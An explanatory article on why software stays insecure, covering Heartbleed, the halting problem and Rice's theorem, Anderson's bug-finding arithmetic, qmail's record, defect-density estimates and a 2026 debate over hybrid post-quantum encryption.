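# Software complexity, defect density and undecidability as barriers to security

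## Defects, vulnerabilities and undecidable questions

Software security is the part of computer science that studies how to keep programs working within their rules when someone is trying to make them break those rules. Many security experts attribute its poor record to technical causes: large programs keep some mistakes however long people test them, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is correct, and every added feature gives attackers more to work on. If they are right, care and money can reduce the insecurity of software but never remove it.

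A *defect*, also called a bug or flaw, is a mistake in a program that can make it behave in unintended ways. A *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as the rule that strangers may not read a server's passwords. An *exploit* is the input or procedure the attacker uses to do so.

### One missing check

In April 2014 news broke of Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a free library of C code that web servers use to encrypt their traffic. The trouble lay in a small feature, the heartbeat, with which one computer checks that the other end of an encrypted connection is still there. It sends a short message and the other end sends back a copy. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, laid down the format: one byte for the type of message, two bytes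 that give the length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. In outline, OpenSSL's routine for answering did this:

```
n = the number in the message's length field
reply = a new block of memory with room for n bytes
copy n bytes into reply, starting at the payload
send reply
```

The routine never compared n with the size of the message that arrived. An attacker could send a single byte of payload and write 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold, in the length field. The routine then copied the payload and whatever followed the message in the server's memory, and the server sent all of it back to the attacker. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014) lists the server's long-term private keys, the keys of current sessions, and passwords among the data that could leak. Each message yielded up to 64 kilobytes,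 and the attacker could send as many messages as they liked.

Bojanova (2024), in *Bugs Framework (BF)*, a classification of security defects for the US standards agency NIST, traces how the missing check leads to the leak. Without the check, the program accepts a number that does not match the data. It uses that number as the size of the copy, reads past the end of the array, and exposes the memory there in its reply. Only the missing check is a mistake in the code, since the copying instruction worked as designed on a bad number. Adding the check therefore removes the vulnerability, while a change later in the chain only reduces its effects. The repair added a couple of comparisons, and the routine now drops the message if 1 + 2 + n + 16 exceeds the number of bytes received.

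Bojanova also identifies a second defect, a failure to erase sensitive data from memory after use, and argues that the leak was harmful only because both defects were present. This is probably too simple. Cryptography Engineering notes that OpenSSL kept its private keys in the same memory, and that a server cannot erase a key it is still using.

A few days later, Frank Li found nearly the same mistake in GnuTLS, a rival library. GnuTLS checked the length field against the combined size of the payload and padding instead of the payload alone. *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)* (Li, 2014) describes sending a request with a length one too large and getting back one byte of the padding he had sent. This was a defect because GnuTLS broke the rules of the format, but it was not a vulnerability because the sender received nothing he did not already have.

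Most defects are not vulnerabilities. A defect becomes one only if an outsider can supply the input that triggers it and the result breaks a rule that someone cares about. A misdrawn menu fails both conditions, and a total that is wrong by a penny usually fails the second. But the difference between a harmless defect and a disastrous one can be very small. A single comparison separated the harmless case in GnuTLS from the disaster in OpenSSL.

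### The vocabulary, on the same example

*Defect density* is the number of defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC), and *vulnerability density* counts only the vulnerabilities. According to the line numbers in Bojanova's listing, OpenSSL's heartbeat routine has 33 lines from its start to the faulty copy. One defect in 33 lines is about 30 per KLOC, but this figure doesn't generalise, because the measure is meaningful only over large bodies of code. The measure also includes only the defects that someone has found, and it gives Heartbleed the same weight as the error in GnuTLS.

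The *attack surface* of a system is the set of parts through which an outsider can send input, take output or call functions. The heartbeat extension enlarged OpenSSL's attack surface because, under the rules Seggelmann and colleagues wrote, a request can arrive at almost any time during a connection and the other side should answer it. They wrote that the extension introduced no new security considerations. This was a fair judgement of the protocol, but OpenSSL's code for it turned out to be vulnerable. The software company Synopsys pointed out that copies of OpenSSL compiled without the heartbeat feature were not vulnerable.

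A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. The heartbeat specification required the receiver to silently discard any message whose payload length is too large, but OpenSSL's programmers left out that check. Many programs have no specification beyond what their programmers had in mind, so people can disagree about whether a given behaviour is a defect.

*Memory safety* is a guarantee, usually provided by the programming language, that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. C does not provide it. In a memory-safe language, the copy would have stopped with an error at the end of the array. The missing check would still have been a defect, and perhaps a way to break a connection, but the keys would not have leaked. When a program writes past the end of an array, an attacker can sometimes overwrite the return addresses that control what runs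 next, and so run their own code, according to *CWE-787 Detail* (2009), CVE Find's copy of an entry in a public catalogue of weakness types. The entry lists C and C++ as languages where this weakness is common.

*Fuzzing* is testing a program automatically with many generated inputs. A fuzzer that knew the message format would easily have caught Heartbleed. With a one-byte payload and minimum padding, only two of the 65,536 possible values of the length field are small enough to be legitimate, so a random value almost always triggers the fault. Reading too far often causes no crash, so engineers build the program with extra checks that report bad memory accesses as it runs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2009), another copy of the catalogue, rates such checks as moderately effective because they need crafted inputs, such as a fuzzer's, to reach the faulty code, and they report the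 bad access but not the mistake that led to it.

Fuzzing tests a program only on the inputs tried. A better tool would analyze the code of any program and report with certainty whether any input could make it access memory outside an array's bounds.

### Why the perfect tool cannot exist

Alan Turing proved the underlying result in 1936 for a question that looks simpler. The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Machiry's *Undecidability of Program Properties* gives the proof in a few lines of code, as follows.

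Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program and an input for it, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Then anyone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.

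If D halts when run on its own text, then H must have output "halts", which makes D loop forever. If D runs forever, then H must have output "runs forever", which makes D halt. Both cases are contradictions, and the only assumption was that H exists, so H cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question of this kind is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every case in finite time. Machiry extends the result to arrays. Take any program M and input x, and build a new program that creates a one-element array, runs M on x, and then reads beyond the end of the array. The new program reads out of bounds only if M halts, so a perfect detector of out-of-bounds reads would solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist. The argument has a small gap, because M might itself read outside some array and then run forever. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, fixes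 the same gap in a proof about viruses by first converting M into a version that cannot perform the behavior being detected but halts in exactly the same cases. The simpler way to do this for arrays is to run M in an interpreter that keeps all of M's memory in a single growing store, so that M's stray reads land inside the store and M continues as before. Adding bounds checks to M would be harder, because the new version would have to loop forever after a failed check if M would have run forever, and nobody can tell in advance which failures those are.

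Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, generalises these results. Every property of what programs compute is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. The lecture notes *Rice's theorem* give as examples whether a program returns 0 on input 0 and whether it finishes on every input. The theorem covers only properties of the function from inputs to outputs. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, or of its execution, such as whether it reads outside an array, so the array case needs a separate argument. A security tool that checks a property the theorem covers, and always gives an answer, must sometimes give a wrong one.

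### Undecidable, infeasible, unknown

People say "you can't know whether a program is safe" and may mean any of three different things.

*Undecidable* describes a question about an infinite family of programs. Turing's theorem does not rule out answering that question for an individual program. For example, anyone who reads the four lines above can see that OpenSSL's heartbeat routine was unsafe.

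A question is *decidable but infeasible* if an algorithm could answer it but would take too long to run. Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with finite memory has finitely many configurations, so if it runs for more steps than there are configurations, it must have repeated one and will repeat forever. The halting problem can therefore be solved for real machines by running the program for that many steps and checking whether it has halted. Evans works this out for a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2 to the power 131,072 configurations. (Evans gives this as an 81-digit number, but it has 39,457 digits.) The method is correct, but no computer could finish that many steps.

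*Unknown* means that nobody has settled the case yet. Machiry's example is a program of a few lines that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program always ends. As of September 2026, ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, still listed the conjecture as open.

The best census of such cases comes from volunteers who study Turing machines, the simple computers in Turing's proof, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. The volunteers have determined whether each machine with two symbols and five rule-states halts when started on a blank tape. bbchallenge reports that the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* recorded 608 six-state machines still unsettled on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent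 ones once. One of them, Antihydra, resembles the Collatz problem, as Brubaker explains in *Why busy beaver hunters fear the Antihydra*, so researchers expect it to remain unsettled.

An unresolved case of the halting problem can later be settled, sometimes quickly. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia described a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), lists the result. Nobody knew then whether the machine would halt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models, which means the machine runs forever. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) includes the hypothesis among dozens of open problems solved within months. The proof settles the question for this machine, but the general halting problem remains undecidable.

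Proofs about individual programs are still possible. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. For the heartbeat, the specification might be that a reply contains only bytes that the sender sent. OpenSSL's old routine violates this specification. GnuTLS's faulty routine meets it but would fail a proof against the full published format, so what a proof guarantees depends heavily on the specification chosen. The *trusted computing base* is everything that a proof or security guarantee relies on without verification, typically including the processor and often the compiler that turns source code into instructions.

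### Trained weights

All of this vocabulary was developed for code that people write, and a trained neural network is different. Its written code is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by a set of numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers, called *weights*, determine what the network does, and large networks have billions of them. Nobody chooses them individually. Training starts from roughly random values and adjusts them gradually so that the network's outputs score better on examples or on some other measure of success.

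Engineers could fix the OpenSSL bug that leaked keys by finding where a check was missing and adding it. A language model that gives out instructions for a poison cannot be fixed this way, because no one wrote the rule it broke as a line of code. Developers can instead train the network further or put a filter around it, and then test again. Most networks also lack a specification. They are scored on examples, and the score does not define good behaviour on other inputs. Defect density has no obvious meaning for a network, which has no lines of code to count, although the software that loads and runs it has ordinary defects.

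The concept of an attacker transfers reasonably well from software to neural networks. An *adversarial input* is an input chosen to make a trained network fail, much as the false length field was chosen in Heartbleed. Heartbleed also shows why a failure rate should be stated with its conditions. Honest clients put the true length in the field, so the heartbeat routine leaked nothing in normal use, but an attacker could make it leak at will. In the sense that matters for networks, a system is *reliably safe* if it fails in a specified harmful way no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. This standard is much easier to meet when the conditions exclude attackers.

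It is not obvious which of the classical limits apply to neural networks. A network of fixed size that makes a single pass from input to output always finishes. If its numbers have limited precision, questions about that pass are decidable, though answering them may be infeasible. A network that writes text, reads it back and runs other programs is closer to Turing's general case. The open questions are whether the limits on security are intrinsic to software or result from how people have built it so far, and whether they apply to a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

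## Two views: insecurity as intrinsic and insecurity as curable

People who think software is insecure by nature usually blame its complexity. In the words of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, "The worst enemy of security is complexity." Schneier (1999) argued in *A Plea for Simplicity* that engineers build a product, test it, fix what fails and test again, but some bugs still get through. Security suffers most from this, because a test of an ordinary feature checks that something happens, while a test of security would have to check that nothing bad can happen whatever an attacker tries. Only an analysis of the whole system could establish that, and every added option, interface and interaction makes the analysis harder. Products can also make each other less secure. For example, macro viruses had recently turned Word and Excel into ways of attacking a computer.

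Schneier added that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw. He was nearly right, because beta testers are ordinary users and even Heartbleed leaked nothing in normal use, but the claim does not extend to fuzzing.

Colin Percival reached the same conclusion while writing Tarsnap, an online backup service, and explained it in *Complexity is insecurity* (2009). If programmers make a fixed number of mistakes per line, which he thought roughly true, a program twice as long has twice as many bugs. More authors mean more misunderstandings, as when two programmers each assume that the other's function checks an input. Bugs also survive longest in code that seldom runs, because users and reviewers spend little time there, and an attacker can often make that code run by requesting an obsolete version of a protocol. Percival's example was OpenSSL, where researchers found Heartbleed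 in an optional feature five years later. The SSL protocol offered three ways to authenticate messages, four to encrypt them and six to exchange keys, or up to 72 combinations, most of them hardly used. Tarsnap has one of each, so every connection uses all of that code. Even so, Percival expected his 15,000 lines to contain some bugs.

In *Complexity and Security*, Bellovin (2020) gives a reason to expect worse than proportional growth. To understand a program, a programmer must keep track of how its lines affect each other, and n lines form about n² pairs. Dividing the program into m modules reduces this to about m(n/m)² + (mε)², where ε can be read as the number of lines that each module exposes to the others. A program of 10,000 lines has 100 million pairs. Splitting it into 100 modules of 100 lines, with five lines exposed per module, reduces this to 1.25 million. Good structure therefore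 helps a great deal, but Bellovin doubts that it can make everything simple, and writes that nobody can build a simple browser for today's web.

### Why complexity keeps growing

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, offered an explanation for why engineers who dislike complexity keep producing it in a 2018 talk at a conference organised by NATO. *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, summarises it. For most of history a complicated machine cost more to build than a simple one, but computing has reversed this. A general-purpose processor can imitate any simpler device with the right program, and factories make so many of these processors that the smallest cost pennies. A thermostat maker would pay far more for a custom circuit than for a general-purpose processor and a program that makes it act like a thermostat. Similarly, a huge general-purpose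 operating system is free, while a small one written for a single purpose is expensive.

Dullien borrowed the novelist Robert Heinlein's observation that nobody designing an electric motor would attach a bathtub to it just because one was available. "Software makes adding bathtubs, bouquets of flowers, and rocks, almost free," Dullien said.

A processor's unused abilities remain in the device. *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (CyberSecPolitics, 2018) paraphrases Dullien's argument that software makes a complex processor act as a simple machine, and that an exploit unlocks the complexity again. An attacker who breaks into a thermostat gains a computer. An average laptop contains about 40 processors, each with built-in software that the owner has no good way to inspect. Dullien accepted that security had improved greatly over the previous 15 years, but he thought complexity had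 grown faster, and he gave society a 10% chance of getting this right.

Dullien's argument is the most useful of these because it explains why the problem persists even though people deplore it. But the argument is about prices, and it shows only that few people will pay for a simple machine, not that such a machine would be insecure. Schneier and Percival both recommend simpler systems, which would be odd advice if insecurity were intrinsic to software. They defend the narrower claim that large, complicated programs are insecure and that people will keep wanting them.

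### A million rare bugs

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, quantified the attacker's advantage in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). His example is a large program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into the British Army's computers, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends them, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

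If each of a million bugs appears on average once in a billion hours, some bug appears about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy can expect to find one in his year. The chance that Brian has found any particular bug after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/M), where M is a billion hours. After 10 million hours this is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%, so Brian finds about 10,000 bugs but has only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from its assumptions. Anderson's later textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* gives the correct figures.

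In the chapter, Anderson also supposed that the defender recruits 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises the effort to 100 million hours a year. After ten years, the defender has a 63% chance of knowing any given bug. The attacker has found about ten bugs by then, and the chance that the defender knows all of them is only about 1%. Anderson concluded that the attacker has "thermodynamics on his side", and that nothing can stop even a modestly equipped attacker from breaking a large system with enough different vulnerabilities.

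The conclusion changes if the defender can search much harder. The table below assumes that the defender fixes every bug found before the attacker starts looking.

| Defender's testing (hours) | Chance of having found a given bug | Bugs left | Attacker's average time to find one (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 990,000 | 1,010 |
| 100 million | 10% | 905,000 | 1,105 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 368,000 | 2,718 |
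| 10 billion | 99.995% | 45 | 22 million |

Extra effort achieves almost nothing until the defender's hours exceed the time that a typical bug takes to find, and then it achieves almost everything. At Anderson's rate of 2,000 hours per graduate, 10 billion hours in a year would take five million graduates, so in 2001 it was reasonable to ignore the last row. A little over a million computers running all year could supply the same hours, if computers could do the work.

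The number of bugs determines how long Paddy has to look, but it does not affect Brian's 1%, which depends only on his hours and how hard each bug is to find. With 100 bugs instead of a million, Paddy would need 10 million hours. A defender can therefore search harder or start with fewer bugs, and Anderson mostly considered the second option. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100 helpers, which changes little. If half of them are stack overflows, a common way of writing past the end of an array, a better compiler might remove that half at once. The defender can also make the security-critical part of the system so small that people can find all its bugs, which is what the textbook chapter recommends.

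The table is too kind to the defender in one respect, because it makes every bug equally hard to find. Real bugs vary enormously. Testers find the easy ones first, so after t hours most of the remaining bugs are ones that take longer than t hours to appear. In Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*|

The rate of failures after t hours falls only as K/t, where K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code. Researchers first saw this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Under this rule, going from one billion to 10 billion hours makes the attacker's task ten times harder, compared with about 8,000 times harder in the table.

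### A mail server with four known bugs

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular program of its kind. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) reported that nobody had found one and raised the offer to $1,000. By then more than a million mail servers ran qmail, and he knew of four bugs in its 1.0 releases.

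The 1998 version of qmail had 124,540 words of code, and Sendmail's release of the same year had 232,188. Sendmail's release notes list hundreds of bugs in its versions from those years, far more than qmail recorded. Sendmail was less than twice as long, so a fixed rate of bugs per line cannot account for the difference. Each project decided what to record as a bug, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

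Bernstein starts from the same arithmetic as Percival. If there is one bug in every N words of code, a computer with 10,000N words has about 10,000 bugs. But he thinks engineers can lower the rate by changing their tools. In C, for example, adding one to the largest representable integer usually gives a large negative number. A better language would make room for the larger number, which would eliminate a class of mistakes.

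Bernstein also cut the amount of code, writing on his website that "Security holes can't show up in features that don't exist." Sendmail has its own routines for looking up mailing lists and for checking which users may read which files. qmail keeps the instructions for each list in a separate file and leaves the lookups and checks to the operating system, which already does both for every other program.

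Bernstein's last remedy is to reduce the amount of code that anyone has to trust. A program that unpacks JPEG pictures can run in a sandbox, where it can only read the compressed picture and write out the pixels. An attacker who takes over the program with a malicious file can then only choose what picture appears. Anyone who supplies a picture can already do that, so bugs in the program no longer matter for security. He admits that he isolated none of qmail's code this way, and that qmail stayed secure because it had so few bugs.

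In 2020, the security company Qualys found a way to break into qmail remotely. According to its advisory, quoted in *15 years later* (Unangst, 2020), the vulnerability was one of three that came to light in 2005 and were never fixed because they seemed impossible to exploit in a default installation. *Remote Code Execution in qmail* (Qualys, 2020) presents an exploit that works against an unpatched default installation on Debian 10, a version of Linux, given about 8 gigabytes of memory. Qualys reported that Bernstein blames the operating system's startup scripts, not qmail. In 2007, he had similarly argued that a counter he had failed to check was harmless because the standard configuration limits memory. Whether the fault lies with qmail or the scripts, qmail's security depended on conditions outside the program. Still, one remote break-in over more than two decades is a remarkable record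 for a program that accepts messages from strangers.

Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complains that Bernstein compares qmail only with Sendmail and ignores Postfix, Exim and Courier. The objection weakens Bernstein's claim to be exceptional more than the view that insecurity is curable. If other teams also wrote secure mail servers, writing secure software does not depend on one unusual programmer.

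Guido (2014), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, generalized from such cases, arguing that a program's architecture determines how many bugs it has and that its developers control the architecture. His examples of programs with few bugs are qmail, the file server vsftpd, and OpenSSH, which gives secure access to remote computers. All three change slowly and follow well-understood specifications. At the other extreme, companies sometimes rewrite the JavaScript interpreters in browsers several times a year to make them faster, probably adding bugs as fast as they fix them. Keeping bugs few this way therefore depends on conditions that browsers cannot easily meet, because the web still lacks the settled rules that email had in 1997, and a browser that stopped changing would lose its users.

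### Finite defects

Guido wrote in 2014 that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, could buy new bugs in its browser almost whenever it wanted for less than $1,000 each. He also thought that automated bug-hunting might one day let the owners of programs like Firefox find nearly all their bugs at once. In April 2026 Mozilla announced that this was achievable. Its engineers had searched Firefox with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and fixed 271 vulnerabilities as a result.

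Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* attributes attackers' old advantage to a gap between two ways of finding bugs. Fuzzers are cheap to run but reach some parts of the code poorly. Expert researchers find what fuzzers miss by reasoning about the source code, but they are few and work slowly. An attacker can spend months of expert time on a single bug, while the defender has to cover the whole program. A model that reasons about code as well as experts do makes these bugs cheap to find, so attackers gain much less from spending months on one.

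This would not be enough if the code also held bugs that no expert could understand. Mozilla thinks Firefox has no such bugs, because people designed it in modules so that others could reason about its correctness. An elite human researcher could have found every bug the model found, and Mozilla's engineers knew of no kind of bug that humans could find but the model could not. The engineers concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

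The first half of that conclusion is trivially true, since any finite program has finitely many places to make a mistake. The evidence for the second half is weaker than it looks. Bugs that neither people nor models can find would be missing from both lists, so the lists could agree even if such bugs exist. The argument from design is better, because it gives a reason why the hardest bugs to find in Firefox should not be much harder than those already found.

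Anderson's two models show how much depends on that reason. Suppose a new tool makes every bug a thousand times easier to find, for both sides. If all the bugs started out equally hard to find, Brian's original 10 million hours leave 45 of them, and Paddy's chance of finding one in 1,000 hours drops from about 63% to about 4%. If bugs of every difficulty exist, and the K/t rule holds, Paddy's chance does not change, because the tool clears away the old bugs but brings harder ones within reach of both sides. Mozilla is in effect assuming that there is a limit to how hard Firefox's bugs are to find.

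In a footnote to its argument, Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the programming, code may outgrow human understanding, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore wants browsers and operating systems to remain comprehensible to people. The warning closely fits the intrinsic view because it makes the cure for insecurity depend on controlling complexity.

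Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, nevertheless endorsed Mozilla's conclusion, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Earlier that month, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, he had called code without vulnerabilities an impossible goal but allowed that very good tools could make code "essentially vulnerability-free". In 1999, by contrast, he saw no choice except between simplicity and ever-decreasing security. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* also predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders, as thorough searches replace the incomplete ones that scarce labour allowed, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches reach users slowly.

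### Who bears the loss

The main alternative to technical explanations of insecurity is that the people who could make software safer do not bear the losses when it fails. Anderson wrote his 2001 paper chiefly to argue this, and his best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Software companies also have reasons to neglect security. The first product to win a market tends to keep it, so companies profit from shipping early and fixing problems later, and strict security drives away the outside developers a new platform needs. The sellers "don't pay", as Anderson told an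 interviewer in TechRadar's *Security and your mother's Linux box*. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore judged that incentives were becoming as important as technical design for making systems dependable. Incentives explain well why few companies work as Bernstein did, but not why Percival, who advertised his service to "the truly paranoid" and had every reason to be careful, still expected bugs in his own code.

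Anderson supplied arguments to both sides. His arithmetic makes the attacker look unstoppable, but in his economic analysis, much of the insecurity comes from liability and market power, which laws can change. He draws on both when he says that a small trusted core would overcome the attacker's statistical advantage, but that platform companies are unlikely to build one because it would make developers' work harder. Schneier's 1999 essay likewise blames insecurity on both complexity and the lack of any liability for insecure software.

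### Where the views part

Percival expects the number of bugs to grow in proportion to the amount of code, while Bellovin's argument about pairs of lines suggests that it could grow faster. Bernstein and Guido think that design and slow change matter more than length. Counting defects in programs of different sizes and ages can test these claims.

Mozilla expects a good enough search to find all the bugs in a program, while the K/t rule predicts that each tenfold increase in effort will uncover another batch. The two views therefore imply different rates of discovery as searching intensifies. In a September 2026 post on Microsoft's patches, Schneier predicted that the number of vulnerabilities found would rise and then fall as AIs exhaust the supply.

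Undecidability plays only a small part in these arguments. Neither Schneier's 1999 essay nor Percival's mentions it, and both rest on experience with complicated systems. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post about Firefox cited Turing and Gödel to argue that nobody can get correct software by writing incorrect software and then finding all the bugs. The commenter proposed writing programs together with proofs that they work instead. Whether Turing's and Gödel's theorems count against bug-hunting but not against proof depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

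Formal proof would settle much of the dispute if it were feasible for the programs people use. Guido suggested that governments let the makers of critical software choose between formally proving it correct and paying into a fund for bug bounties. Dullien objects that nobody can write a secure program for hardware they cannot trust, and that a proof about the program assumes the hardware is trustworthy.

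## How flaws grow with code size and features

Percival's rule is that a program twice as long has twice as many bugs. Using it to predict the number of bugs requires a defect density, usually given as 15 to 50 defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) and sometimes as 5 to 50, but neither range has a solid source.

The first figure comes from Steve McConnell's *Code Complete*, a popular handbook for programmers. *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), a post on a software tester's blog, quotes it as the industry average for delivered code, presumably from the first edition. The 2004 edition, as quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides *Defects Density*, gives an average of 1 to 25 defects per KLOC. McConnell also reports that Microsoft found 10 to 20 defects per KLOC while testing its programs and 0.5 in the released products, so the measured density can differ by a factor of 20 or more depending on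 when defects are counted.

The second range reached security people through a 2004 mailing-list discussion. King (2004) remembered a passage on the subject in Hoglund and McGraw's book *Exploiting Software*, which he thought cited a couple of studies. In *Code Complexity vs. Security*, athena (2004) paraphrases the range as 5 bugs per KLOC for a system after rigorous quality assurance and 50 for one whose makers tested only its features. The poster guesses that the numbers come from "an IBM study somewhere" and mentions a vendor whose marketing credited IBM with one bug per 1,500 lines, which is about 0.7 per KLOC and far below the range.

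### One flaw in 400

Dan Geer, a security researcher at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, used such figures in *Curves of Error* (Geer, 2019) to estimate how many attacks the world's new code makes possible. He assumed 40 flaws per KLOC, based on an old rule of thumb of 25 to 50, and 0.1 vulnerabilities per KLOC, a figure from Veracode, which scans its customers' code. At those rates, one flaw in 400 is a vulnerability.

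Geer then rounded this up to one in 100, to be on the cautious side. He assumed 100 billion new lines a year, a 1 in 200 chance that someone turns a given vulnerability into a working attack, and an even chance that the public hears of it:

100 billion × 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 100,000 new exploits a year

The original figure of one in 400 would give 25,000. Geer compared the exercise to estimating the number of intelligent species in the galaxy, and the results deserve about as little trust.

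The 400-to-1 ratio is unreliable because Geer's 40 is a guess at all the mistakes in the code, while Veracode's 0.1 covers only what its tools reported. Coverity, another vendor, scanned 17.5 million lines of open-source code for the US government and found an average of 0.434 defects per KLOC across 32 projects, according to Chelf's *Measuring software quality*. That is about a hundredth of Geer's figure. Dividing Veracode's 0.1 by Coverity's 0.434 would make nearly one defect in four a vulnerability, but this ratio is also unreliable because the two companies' tools look for different things. Most defects are probably still harmless to security.

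### One CVE per thousand lines

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) collected 312 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that affected eight cryptographic libraries between 2010 and 2020. They tested whether more code brings more vulnerabilities using four releases of OpenSSL, whose records show which release introduced each vulnerability.

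| OpenSSL release | Year | Net lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 2005 | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 | 2010 | 15,510 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 1.0.1 | 2012 | 18,766 | 33 | 1.8 |
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 22,236 | 25 | 1.1 |

Together that makes 98 CVEs in about 80,000 lines, or 1.2 per thousand lines. This is a lower bound because it excludes vulnerabilities that nobody had found by 2021.

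Blessing and colleagues report a strong rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and CVEs introduced, but their own figures give 0.4. The smallest release introduced the fewest CVEs, but the one with the most CVEs was only third in size. Four releases in random order would give a correlation of at least 0.4 three times in eight, so this table can't show that bigger releases are worse. It does show that the number of CVEs per line added varied by a factor of more than two within a single project.

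Blessing and colleagues also compared OpenSSL with other software. Mozilla's cryptographic library NSS had 0.45 CVEs per KLOC of new code, Ubuntu Linux 0.40, and the network analyser Wireshark 0.29. The researchers concluded that cryptographic code produces vulnerabilities at a higher rate than other code. But NSS's rate is barely above Ubuntu's, so the conclusion rests mainly on OpenSSL, which people searched intensely for flaws after Heartbleed. Mistakes in handling memory made up 37% of the vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries, while cryptographic mistakes made up about 27%.

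### The argument of July 2026

The OpenSSL ratio came up five years later in a dispute about encryption standards. Internet engineers are adding methods that should resist quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, but they disagree about whether to keep the older elliptic-curve method running beside the new one. In a message to the Crypto Forum Research Group's mailing list, Bernstein (2026) proposed estimating that any new algorithm will produce one CVE for every 1,000 lines it adds to cryptographic libraries, and that one in eight of those CVEs will be severe.

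He had already applied the ratio to ML-KEM in *Bugs happen* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. An ML-KEM implementation usually takes more than 1,000 lines of code, and there are at least 18 major libraries for encrypted web traffic. If each had its own implementation, the ratio would predict about 18 CVEs, two of them severe.

The rule's one in 1,000 counts CVEs of every kind, but its one in eight applies only to cryptographic CVEs, which tend to be milder. On the newer of two severity scales, Blessing and colleagues rated 99 CVEs as high or critical, and only 11 of those were cryptographic. The rule therefore understates the severe cases for a library as a whole. It may overstate the total for a piece of pure mathematics like ML-KEM, since nearly three-quarters of the CVEs behind the one-in-1,000 figure were not cryptographic. It's hard to say which error is larger.

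Peter Gutmann took the dispute to a second mailing list in *Complexity vs. security* (Gutmann, 2026), where he cited the ratio to criticize standards groups that keep adding features and proposed that they remove something whenever they add something. Neuhaus (2026), replying under the same title, loved the proposal but distrusted the counting, though he had not read the study. He had once looked for trends in how fast projects such as the Apache web server fixed their CVEs and found none. Playing devil's advocate, Leichter (2026), also in *Complexity vs. security*, asked whether the finding was an argument against running two kinds of encryption together.

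More code probably does mean more CVEs, but the cr.yp.to blog had pointed out two weeks earlier that an attacker has to break both the ML-KEM layer and the elliptic-curve layer. Suppose 10% of ML-KEM libraries are exploitable and, very pessimistically, half of the elliptic-curve layers are too. If the failures are independent, 5% of users are exposed with both layers and 10% with ML-KEM alone. The code that joins the layers is only a few lines. The argument fails for defects that give an attacker access to the whole program's memory, because then a mistake in either layer exposes both. Bernstein expects such defects to be rare in elliptic-curve code, which is old and well tested. If he is right, adding the elliptic-curve layer makes the system safer even though the number of vulnerabilities goes up.

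### Long files and short files

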